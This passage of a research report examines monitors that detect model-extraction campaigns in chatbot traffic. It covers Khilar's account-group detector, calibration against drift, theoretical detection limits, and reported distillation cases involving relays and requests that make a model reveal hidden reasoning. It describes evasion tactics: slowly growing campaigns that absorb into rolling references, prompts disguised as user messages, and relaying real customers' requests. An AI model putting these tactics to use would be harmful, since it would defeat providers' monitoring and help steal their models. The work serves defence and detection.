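WildChat is the best public source on changes in subject matter. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that writing tasks often made up a third to a half of monthly conversations in 2023 and early 2024. Another category then rose from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. A detector with reference data from 2023 would have compared the 2025 conversations with a very different mix of subjects.

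Some of the change in WildChat comes from automated use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations share its first 500 characters. The number of templated conversations grew greatly after September 2024. They make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M, the larger release of the dataset, and the ten most common templates account for more than 15%. One is a request for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A few programs can therefore change the traffic of a whole service, even if most people's habits stay the same.

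A model release may also change what people ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured how widely each participant's conversations were spread across topics. The spread increased steadily over time and rose markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the release caused the rise.

### A monitor for groups of accounts

Khilar, an independent researcher, used MMD as a baseline for a new monitor in an October 2026 preprint. Each week, the monitor looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way, instead of testing the traffic as a whole.

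1. **Summarise each account.** MiniLM, a small public encoder, converts every query *x* into an embedding φ(*x*). For each of 300 random frequency vectors ω, the monitor computes *f*<sub>a</sub>(ω) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *e*<sup>−*i*ω·φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>)</sup>, summing over the queries of account *a*. Each term is a point on a circle. If the account's queries lie close together, the points have similar directions and add up to a large value. If the queries are scattered, the points mostly cancel.

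2. **Compare it with recent traffic.** The monitor computes *y*<sub>a</sub> = Σ<sup>−½</sup>(*f*<sub>a</sub> − *n*<sub>a</sub>μ) / √*n*<sub>a</sub>, where *n*<sub>a</sub> is the account's number of queries. Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the values for a single benign query, estimated from the four preceding weeks. This subtracts what a typical account of the same size would produce, so a popular subject doesn't look suspicious.

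3. **Find accounts with similar deviations.** The monitor multiplies the vectors of every pair of accounts and puts the results in a matrix. The matrix's top eigenvector gives a large weight to accounts that deviate in the same direction. The fewest accounts that together carry half of the weight become the suspicious group.

4. **Score the group.** The score is log *S*<sub>broad</sub> − log *S*<sub>narrow</sub>. Each *S* measures how concentrated the group's queries are, and is 1 for independent queries. *S*<sub>broad</sub> uses a wide bandwidth, which picks up a shared subject. *S*<sub>narrow</sub> uses a small one, which picks up near-copies.

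Suppose a group has an *S*<sub>broad</sub> of 60 and an *S*<sub>narrow</sub> of 2. Its score is log(60/2), or about 3.4. A group of honest accounts that all use one template might have values of 60 and 30, which gives a score of only about 0.7. A change in traffic that raises both values by the same factor does not affect the score.

The matrix in step 3 handles variety between customers badly. It includes each account's product with itself, which is large for anyone with a single narrow task. The law firm could dominate the top eigenvector without resembling any other account. Khilar therefore developed a "hollowed" version. It first subtracts the week's average vector from each *y*<sub>a</sub> to get *ỹ*<sub>a</sub>, and then uses

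*R*<sub>ab</sub> = *ỹ*<sub>a</sub> · *ỹ*<sub>b</sub> / (‖*ỹ*<sub>a</sub>‖ ‖*ỹ*<sub>b</sub>‖), with *R*<sub>aa</sub> = 0.

This is the cosine of the angle between two accounts' deviations. It depends only on the direction of each deviation, so one unusual customer can't dominate the result. Subtracting the average removes any change that all accounts share. Without that step, the hollowed version raised false alarms in 8.4% of benign windows, which Khilar attributes to drift. With it, there were none in 960 windows.

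Those 960 windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week contain many of the same users. Khilar therefore treats the week as the independent unit, so the result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 12%.

### Recalibrating every week

The monitor sets a threshold by scoring whole past weeks the same way as the current one, comparing each with the four weeks before it. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these scores, which targets a false alarm rate of 1%. "Rolling" calibration uses the eight preceding weeks, and "conformal" calibration uses all earlier weeks.

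Khilar tested the parts of this procedure separately in an early experiment with a target of 5%. The table shows the share of benign windows that set off an alarm over eight later weeks.

| Accounts per window | Threshold and reference both fixed | Rolling threshold | Rolling threshold and recent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.8% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 56.2% | 24.7% | 28.7% |

With 100 accounts, a rolling threshold was enough to meet the 5% false-alarm target. It also raised detection of a 5,000-prompt campaign on a narrow subject from 78% to 93%. With 500 accounts, the rolling threshold halved the false alarms but left them far above 5%, because larger windows contain less random noise and the same drift stands out more.

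The choice of score also mattered, because recalibration didn't make every detector stable. In later tests on the 24 development weeks, with a target false alarm rate of 1%, thresholds fixed on early weeks produced false alarms in 12% of benign windows. With rolling calibration, the score from step 4 had a false alarm rate of 0.7%, while the other detectors, including MMD, ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. Khilar says the score is stable because it is a ratio within one group, which cancels much of the effect of drift and population size.

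Replacing whole past weeks with artificial ones, made by drawing accounts at random from a provider's records, is a common shortcut that also failed. Random drawing breaks up groups of honest accounts that were active together, such as students with the same homework, so benign traffic looks less coordinated than it is.

Khilar had made many design choices after seeing results on the same 24 weeks. For the final evaluation, Khilar therefore fixed all choices in advance and tested them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The next table gives the false alarm rates, again with a target of 1%. "Original" is the monitor from the numbered steps. The "several groups" version takes groups from up to 20 eigenvectors of the hollowed matrix and keeps the highest score. For comparison, the last column shows a simpler detector that looks for subjects with unusually many queries.

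| Test | Original | Hollowed | Several groups | Subject counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 64–252 accounts | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Another encoder, E5-small-v2 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| MiniLM, all accounts with at least five queries | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

The first three detectors stayed fairly close to the target, and Khilar advises providers to plan for twice the intended rate. The hollowed version also caught every campaign of generated mathematics problems in all three tests. This is the best evidence so far that a monitor can follow drift in real chatbot traffic and still detect a sudden campaign.

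The rates are averages over the 17 weeks, and the false alarms were not evenly spread. With MiniLM and the smaller windows, only two or three weeks had any. For the average to reach 1.8% or 1.9%, roughly 10% to 16% of the windows in those weeks must have triggered one. An operator would see no false alarms in most weeks, but in a bad week the rate would be much higher than the average.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1.8% a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 25% over 16 weeks and about 60% over a year, if weeks are independent. Khilar also measured about a quarter over 16 weeks. An alternative rule accumulates evidence from week to week and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. But it takes about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign, and its guarantee holds only if the distribution of benign scores stays the same over time.

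### What the evaluation leaves out

The final evaluation ended on 1 September 2024, just before the large increase in templated conversations that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found in the same dataset, WildChat. The monitor has therefore not been tested on one of the biggest known changes in that dataset.

Benign accounts had already become more alike by then. Khilar measured how coordinated they were by dividing the hollowed matrix's top eigenvalue by its value after shuffling queries between accounts. A ratio of 1 means no more coordination than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider's traffic can become harder to monitor even if its topics stay the same, because a campaign has to stand out from more closely coordinated groups of honest users.

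Some honest customers also look like attackers. Khilar simulated customers who used several accounts to test the model on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. In the final evaluation, the hollowed version flagged these customers every time when they used ten accounts and 34% of the time when they used three. The detector responds to accounts that share an unusual subject, whatever their purpose. The benign windows in the false alarm table included none of these simulated customers, so a provider with many business customers who run tests could have a much higher false alarm rate than the table shows.

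The populations were also small, at most 469 accounts in a week. In simulated populations of up to 1,000 accounts, calibrated thresholds produced false alarms in 14% to 90% of benign windows. A large provider has several hundred times as many accounts. At the rate in the table's last row, the version with several groups would flag about 160 benign accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments, of which 75 came true, 30 were partly right, 74 failed and 5 could not be tested. The failures include the original explanation for the score in step 4, which was that the score recognises generated datasets by their lack of near-copies. Adding exact repeats only reduced detection from 79% to 73%. Publishing the failures makes the work easier to trust, but they also show that intuition predicts these detectors' behaviour poorly. No other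 group has yet repeated the results.

### Retraining, separate references and trusted data

Rolling recalibration is the only remedy for drift that Khilar, Liu and colleagues or Pal and colleagues have shown to work on changing traffic. It adds little work, since the provider only has to store several weeks of embeddings and score them again.

For VarDetect, Pal and colleagues propose retraining the VAE when the security team investigates an alarm and finds that drift caused it. The provider would add the customer's queries to the benign training data and train the network again. They did not test this. Staff would have to review each alarm. Retraining also moves the encodings of all images, so the provider would have to encode the reference set again and check the threshold. If the team mistakenly clears an attacker, the VAE learns to place that attacker's queries in the benign region.

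To handle differences between customers, a provider could give each customer a reference built from its own past queries. The law firm would then look normal as long as it kept summarising judgments. None of the three papers tests this. It would not catch an account that has been extracting the model since its first day, because the reference would contain the attack. Many accounts also have too few queries to build such a reference, since Nixon and colleagues found that most users send relatively few requests.

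A practical version might use separate references only for large, established customers and compare everyone else with the pooled traffic. An attacker could still take over an established account, but would have to change its traffic slowly enough to avoid notice.

Liu and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted core of queries to protect against contamination, and this core could also help with drift. They suggest combining it with rolling recalibration, drift monitoring and checks of the false alarm rate on recent benign data, but their experiments use a fixed reference and test none of this. Trusted queries take effort to collect because someone has to establish that they are benign. They also become outdated, and the provider must then decide which new traffic to trust.

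### A reference that follows drift can absorb an attack

Any automatic update relies on recent traffic being mostly benign. An attacker can exploit this by starting with a small share of the traffic and increasing it slowly. This works because, in the contamination formula, the squared MMD depends on the difference between the attack's share of the window and its share of the reference.

Suppose an attack grows by one percentage point of traffic a week and has reached 20%. The next table compares three references.

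| Reference | Attack share in the reference | Difference from the window | Squared MMD, relative to a pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the attack began | 0% | 20 points | 4% |
| Average of the preceding 12 weeks | 13.5% | 6.5 points | 0.42% |
| Average of the preceding 4 weeks | 17.5% | 2.5 points | 0.06% |

With the four-week reference, the difference stays at 2.5 points however large the attack becomes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 5 points was already hard to detect, and 2.5 points gives only a quarter of that signal. A legitimate new use that grows at the same speed produces the same numbers, so updating the reference more slowly would make the attack easier to detect but also cause more false alarms from the new use.

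Khilar tested this by letting a campaign grow steadily through the eight weeks before the test week. The table compares the monitor's detection rate for that campaign at full size with its rate for a campaign that began suddenly.

| Version and calibration | Sudden campaign | Campaign that grew over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Original, eight preceding weeks | 79% | 32% |
| Original, all earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
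| Hollowed, all earlier weeks | 98% | 32% |
| Several groups, all earlier weeks | 89% | 0% |

A longer calibration history didn't protect the monitor. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so the attack's high scores determine it once they exceed 1% of the history. If all eight weeks contained such scores, the provider would need 800 weeks of history, or about 15 years, to bring their share down to 1%.

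Keeping an old reference helped only partly. In the development weeks, slow growth cut the original version's detection rate from 95% to 12%. A reference frozen from early weeks raised the rate to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%, as expected when an old reference is used on new traffic. This is the closest existing test of trusted seed data. Khilar also tried to detect slow attacks from the growing gap between scores against a frozen reference and scores against a recent one. This method detected only 3% of those attacks, perhaps because ordinary drift also widens the gap.

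A provider can avoid relying on past traffic by running an experiment on suspicious accounts. Khilar simulated one in which the provider slows down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, drift is unlikely to match them. The test raised one false alarm in 120 simulated runs without a campaign. When the flagged group held about half of the colluding accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to the other half. But it takes twelve weeks and slows down any honest customers in the group. In 82% to 98% of runs, it also reacted to an honest team that shared its work between accounts and switched accounts when one became slow.

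## Which extraction campaigns look the same as benign traffic?

A campaign that grows slowly escapes detection because the provider's reference for benign traffic shifts towards it. An attacker can also choose queries distributed like benign ones from the start. The closer the two distributions are, the less accurately any detector can tell them apart.

### A ceiling for every test of query content

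Let *P* be the distribution of benign query batches and *Q* the distribution of batches under attack. If *A* is the set of batches that a test flags, its true positive rate is *Q*(*A*) and its false positive rate is *P*(*A*). The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set of batches can produce:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max<sub>A</sub> |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|.

For every test, therefore,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

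The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no batch in common.

| Kind of batch | Share of benign batches | Share of attack batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly everyday questions | 60% | 40% |
| Mixed | 30% | 35% |
| Mostly mathematics | 10% | 25% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, (20 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 20 percentage points, which is the most by which a test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate. A test that flags all mixed and mathematical batches reaches this limit, but it flags 40% of benign batches to catch 60% of attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the limit would allow a detection rate of up to 21%, but the best test catches only 2.5% of attacks. It flags one in ten mathematical batches, which are only 2.5 times as common under attack.

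A better encoder can't raise the limit, because any rule that uses embeddings still divides the original batches into flagged and unflagged ones, and the formula already covers every such rule. An encoder can, however, lose information. If it gave everyday and mixed batches the same embedding, the distance would fall from 20 points to 15.

Larger windows can raise the limit on detection because small differences between single queries add up. If queries are independent and the distributions of single extraction and benign queries are a distance δ apart, the distance between batches of *n* queries is at most 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>. With δ = 0.001, this bound is 5% for 56 queries, 49% for 670 and 78% for 1,500. With δ = 0, the distance is zero for any number of queries.

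An attacker who resembles benign users delays detection, but avoids it entirely only by matching them exactly. Khilar estimates that the best possible test takes an average of ln(1/α) / *D* weeks to detect a campaign, where α is the permitted false alarm rate and *D* is the KL divergence between the distributions of weekly scores with and without the campaign. If α is 1%, detection takes about 5 weeks at a divergence of 1 and about 46 weeks at 0.1.

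### A theorem about efficient detectors

Two distributions can be far apart but impossible to distinguish in practice because doing so takes too much computation. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) uses this fact to prove a limit on detectors.

Karchmer calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model. Roughly, completeness limits false positives and soundness limits missed attacks.

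The theorem covers models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests on the input, and "polynomial-size" means the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness.

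The assumption concerns a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits, say the first and third. For each of many random strings, they reveal whether the bits in those positions add up to an even or an odd number, so 1011 gives "even" and 1001 gives "odd". A fixed share of the answers, chosen at random, are wrong. The secret positions could be found by solving linear equations if every answer were correct, but with the errors no fast method is known for long strings. Karchmer needs the "subexponential" version of the assumption, under which even algorithms with much more than polynomial running time fail.

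The proof constructs an attack based on covert learning, a method that Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The attacker hides structure in queries that look random, and uses it to decode the answers. An efficient detector that recognised these queries would break the assumption behind the proof. The attacker chooses all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the detector works.

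The theorem rules out a proof of security for all neural networks, because such a proof would have to cover networks that compute small decision trees. It doesn't show that anyone can covertly extract a particular chatbot. The result also depends on the distribution of benign queries. Karchmer extends covert learning to some distributions in which every input feature is independent, but only for functions that depend on very few features. Words in a sentence and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it gives no detection rate for a window of 1,500 queries.

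Karchmer also argues that a complete and sound defence can provide provable security if the model is hard to learn from the queries that the defence lets through. How well a detector protects a model therefore depends partly on how much an attacker can learn from benign-looking queries.

### What an attacker loses by blending in

For each simulated campaign, Khilar trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that an attacker would have collected, then tested this student on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Its accuracy before training was 3.5%. The table shows how much accuracy it gained from 3,000 queries, and how often the hollowed version of Khilar's monitor caught each campaign in a given week.

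| Campaign | Gain in accuracy | Share of the full gain | Weeks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 10.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Half generated problems, half real user prompts | 7.6 points | 73% | 57% |
| Problems rewritten in the style of real users | 4.4 points | 42% | about 0% |
| Real user prompts, with extra mathematics | 2.2 points | 21% | 4% |

The student learned nothing useful from the real prompts in the second campaign, so padding mainly used up the attacker's queries. An attacker who can send more queries can make up the loss. A padded campaign of 10,000 queries gained 12.1 points, more than an unpadded campaign of 3,000 queries.

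For the rewritten campaign, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rephrased mathematics problems to sound like messages from WildChat. A classifier could still separate them from real messages with an AUROC of 97% to 98%, and only 7.9% passed as user-like. Khilar then resampled the prompts to match real ones as closely as possible, which left the equivalent of only 151 distinct prompts. A more capable model might have produced more prompts that resembled real ones.

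The last campaign used only real prompts, half of them about mathematics. Khilar proves that reweighting real prompts keeps an attacker as close as possible to benign traffic for a given share of useful queries. But only about 1.5% of benign queries in WildChat were useful in this sense, so a group of accounts with 50% is still very unusual. Khilar's formula implies that the best possible test, if run on the right accounts, would need only a few queries to detect the campaign. An attacker sending 1,640 queries a week could evade such a test for 12 weeks only by limiting itself to about 51 useful queries beyond the roughly 290 that ordinary users would send in the same number of queries.

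The monitors missed this campaign because they had to find the accounts first. The hollowed version ranked weeks with the campaign above benign weeks, with an AUROC of 97%, but the scores seldom crossed the threshold. Even accounts filled with random real prompts gave an AUROC of 88%, so part of that separation probably came from how Khilar assembled the simulated accounts. Campaigns that escaped these monitors may therefore still be distinguishable from benign traffic.

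The losses also depend on what the student already knows. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already do some mathematics, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and nothing more from 900. Padded and natural-looking prompts worked just as well, so the attacker lost nothing by blending in. Khilar attributes this to the student learning only the format of the answers. A company that distils a rival's model to improve its own strong model may or may not face these losses, depending on whether its model lacks the skill or has it and only needs help to show it.

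The difference between the gains of 4.4 and 2.2 points is also small, about nine problems out of 400. Khilar used two random seeds and one student that lacked the skill, and took the answers from existing datasets instead of querying a live model.

An attacker benefits from a campaign even if the monitor catches it at the first alarm. At 1,640 queries a week, that alarm typically came at the end of the first week, when the student trained on generated problems had already gained 8.8 points.

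### Honest customers who send what a distiller sends

In Khilar's simulation, customers who tested a model from ten accounts looked like distillers to the monitor. In the final evaluation, the original version of the monitor flagged these customers in 87% of weeks and a distillation campaign in 86%. The source of the questions didn't help distinguish the two. In earlier tests, the monitor flagged coordinated accounts in 94% of weeks when they sent problems written by people and in 79% when they sent generated problems.

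Honest groups like these limit detection even if most benign traffic looks nothing like an attack. Suppose an honest group whose queries have exactly the same distribution as the campaign's is active in a share π of benign weeks. A test that catches the campaign with probability β will also flag the honest group with probability β, so it raises an alarm in at least πβ of benign weeks. If the provider permits false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

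β ≤ α / π.

With α = 1%, if an honest group appears in one week out of five, the test can detect the campaign at most 5% of the time. A group that appears in fewer than 1% of weeks imposes no limit. For a large provider whose business customers routinely evaluate models, π could be close to 1, and the test could then detect the campaign only slightly more often than it raises false alarms.

The result assumes that attackers' traffic exactly matches customers' traffic, which may not be true in practice. For example, a customer running an evaluation might repeat the same questions after every model update, while an attacker has little use for a second copy of an answer. Khilar's monitors give a group a lower score for sending near-copies, but they count only those sent within the same week.

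### Campaigns made of real users' requests

The covert campaigns in Khilar's experiments had trouble finding enough prompts that were both useful and natural. A company with its own chatbot can avoid this problem by forwarding its customers' requests to a rival's model and keeping the answers. If the queries from each relaying account have the same distribution as the queries of the customers behind it, no test of query content can distinguish the account's traffic from the customers' own.

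Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such a relay. It reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. In one ten-day period, almost 300,000 requests passed through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

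Whether relayed traffic matches benign traffic exactly depends on how the relay works. One account may carry requests from many unrelated people, so its topics could vary more than a single user's. A relay may also forward only certain requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tagged users of certain coding tools and forwarded requests from some of them, which would concentrate the relayed traffic on programming. That could stand out from general chatbot traffic, but a provider with many programmers as customers would have plenty of similar benign traffic. Khilar didn't simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

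In another case in the report, SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't have to send any extraction queries. The vendors had obtained the transcripts from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Those users sent the queries because they wanted answers, and the extraction began only when someone sold the records. A detector might identify the intermediaries' accounts, but the queries are ordinary use.

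Other campaigns were much easier to recognise from their content. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A near-copy counter or a distribution test can detect this kind of repetition, but benign applications with fixed templates also produce it.

### How many queries each account sends

The reported campaigns varied widely in how many queries they sent per account. In February 2026, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The table compares this with three campaigns from the September report and the 1,500-query traffic window from Liu and colleagues' tests.

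| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Accounts needed to fill a 1,500-query window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February report | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | 3 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 | 1 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 | 6 |
| Moonshot relay, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | 27 |

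The Zhipu average assumes that Anthropic's counts of exchanges and accounts cover the same ten days. The other averages are also rough, and they hide differences within each campaign. By February, for example, Moonshot had sent over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, an average account would have filled a 1,500-query window in about two days.

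A relay account with 56 requests never fills such a window or VarDetect's queue of 100. Pooling 27 of these accounts would fill a window with only relayed requests, but the provider would first have to know which accounts belong together. If a provider that handles 100 million requests a day pooled all its traffic instead, the relay's 30,000 would be 0.03% of it. In the earlier example of the dilution law, an attack at 0.1% needed a window of 2.6 million queries, even though its queries lay far from benign ones.

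Attackers also mix extraction queries with benign traffic. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and combined distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. This lowers the share of attack queries in each account, as in the mixed windows that Liu and colleagues tested, but here the benign queries come from real customers, who may pay for them.

Timing and account data can add evidence when the content of the queries isn't enough. Anthropic attributed campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and other infrastructure data. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used the start and end times of requests to find more of a simulated campaign's accounts once some were known.

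Anthropic can report only the campaigns it found. The campaigns that most resemble ordinary use are the most likely to be missing from the table, so it can't show how common they are.

### What Anthropic's classifier does and doesn't settle

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had led to distillers extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that one of these safeguards is a two-stage classifier with a false positive rate below 0.1%.

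Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and distillers value this reasoning more than the answers. Anthropic withholds the full text, so an attacker has to trick the model into revealing it. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes classifiers trained to recognise direct and indirect requests of this kind, which is a narrower task than detecting extraction in general. Such a request can be suspicious on its own, whereas a mathematics problem becomes suspicious only as part of a larger pattern.

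A false positive rate is hard to interpret without a true positive rate, because a classifier that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. If Anthropic's rate applies to single requests, an honest customer who sends 10,000 could have up to ten blocked by mistake. The drop in extracted reasoning reflects all the safeguards together, including account bans and limits on moving reasoning between accounts, so it isn't a detection rate. It would also miss any extraction that Anthropic failed to notice. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

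OpenAI has published a similar result from an internal test with automated attackers. The average success rate for recovering protected reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. This test also measures resistance to one kind of request, not the ability to find a campaign among ordinary accounts.

Anthropic has not made its classifier's design or test data public, so the classifier's reported success neither confirms nor refutes the methods that compare query embeddings. The classifier also does not solve the problem of relays. If a relay forwards a customer's request for help with a spreadsheet, a classifier of this kind has nothing to detect, because the request contains no attempt to reveal hidden reasoning. The relay operator can still train on the answer, but does not get the full reasoning behind it.
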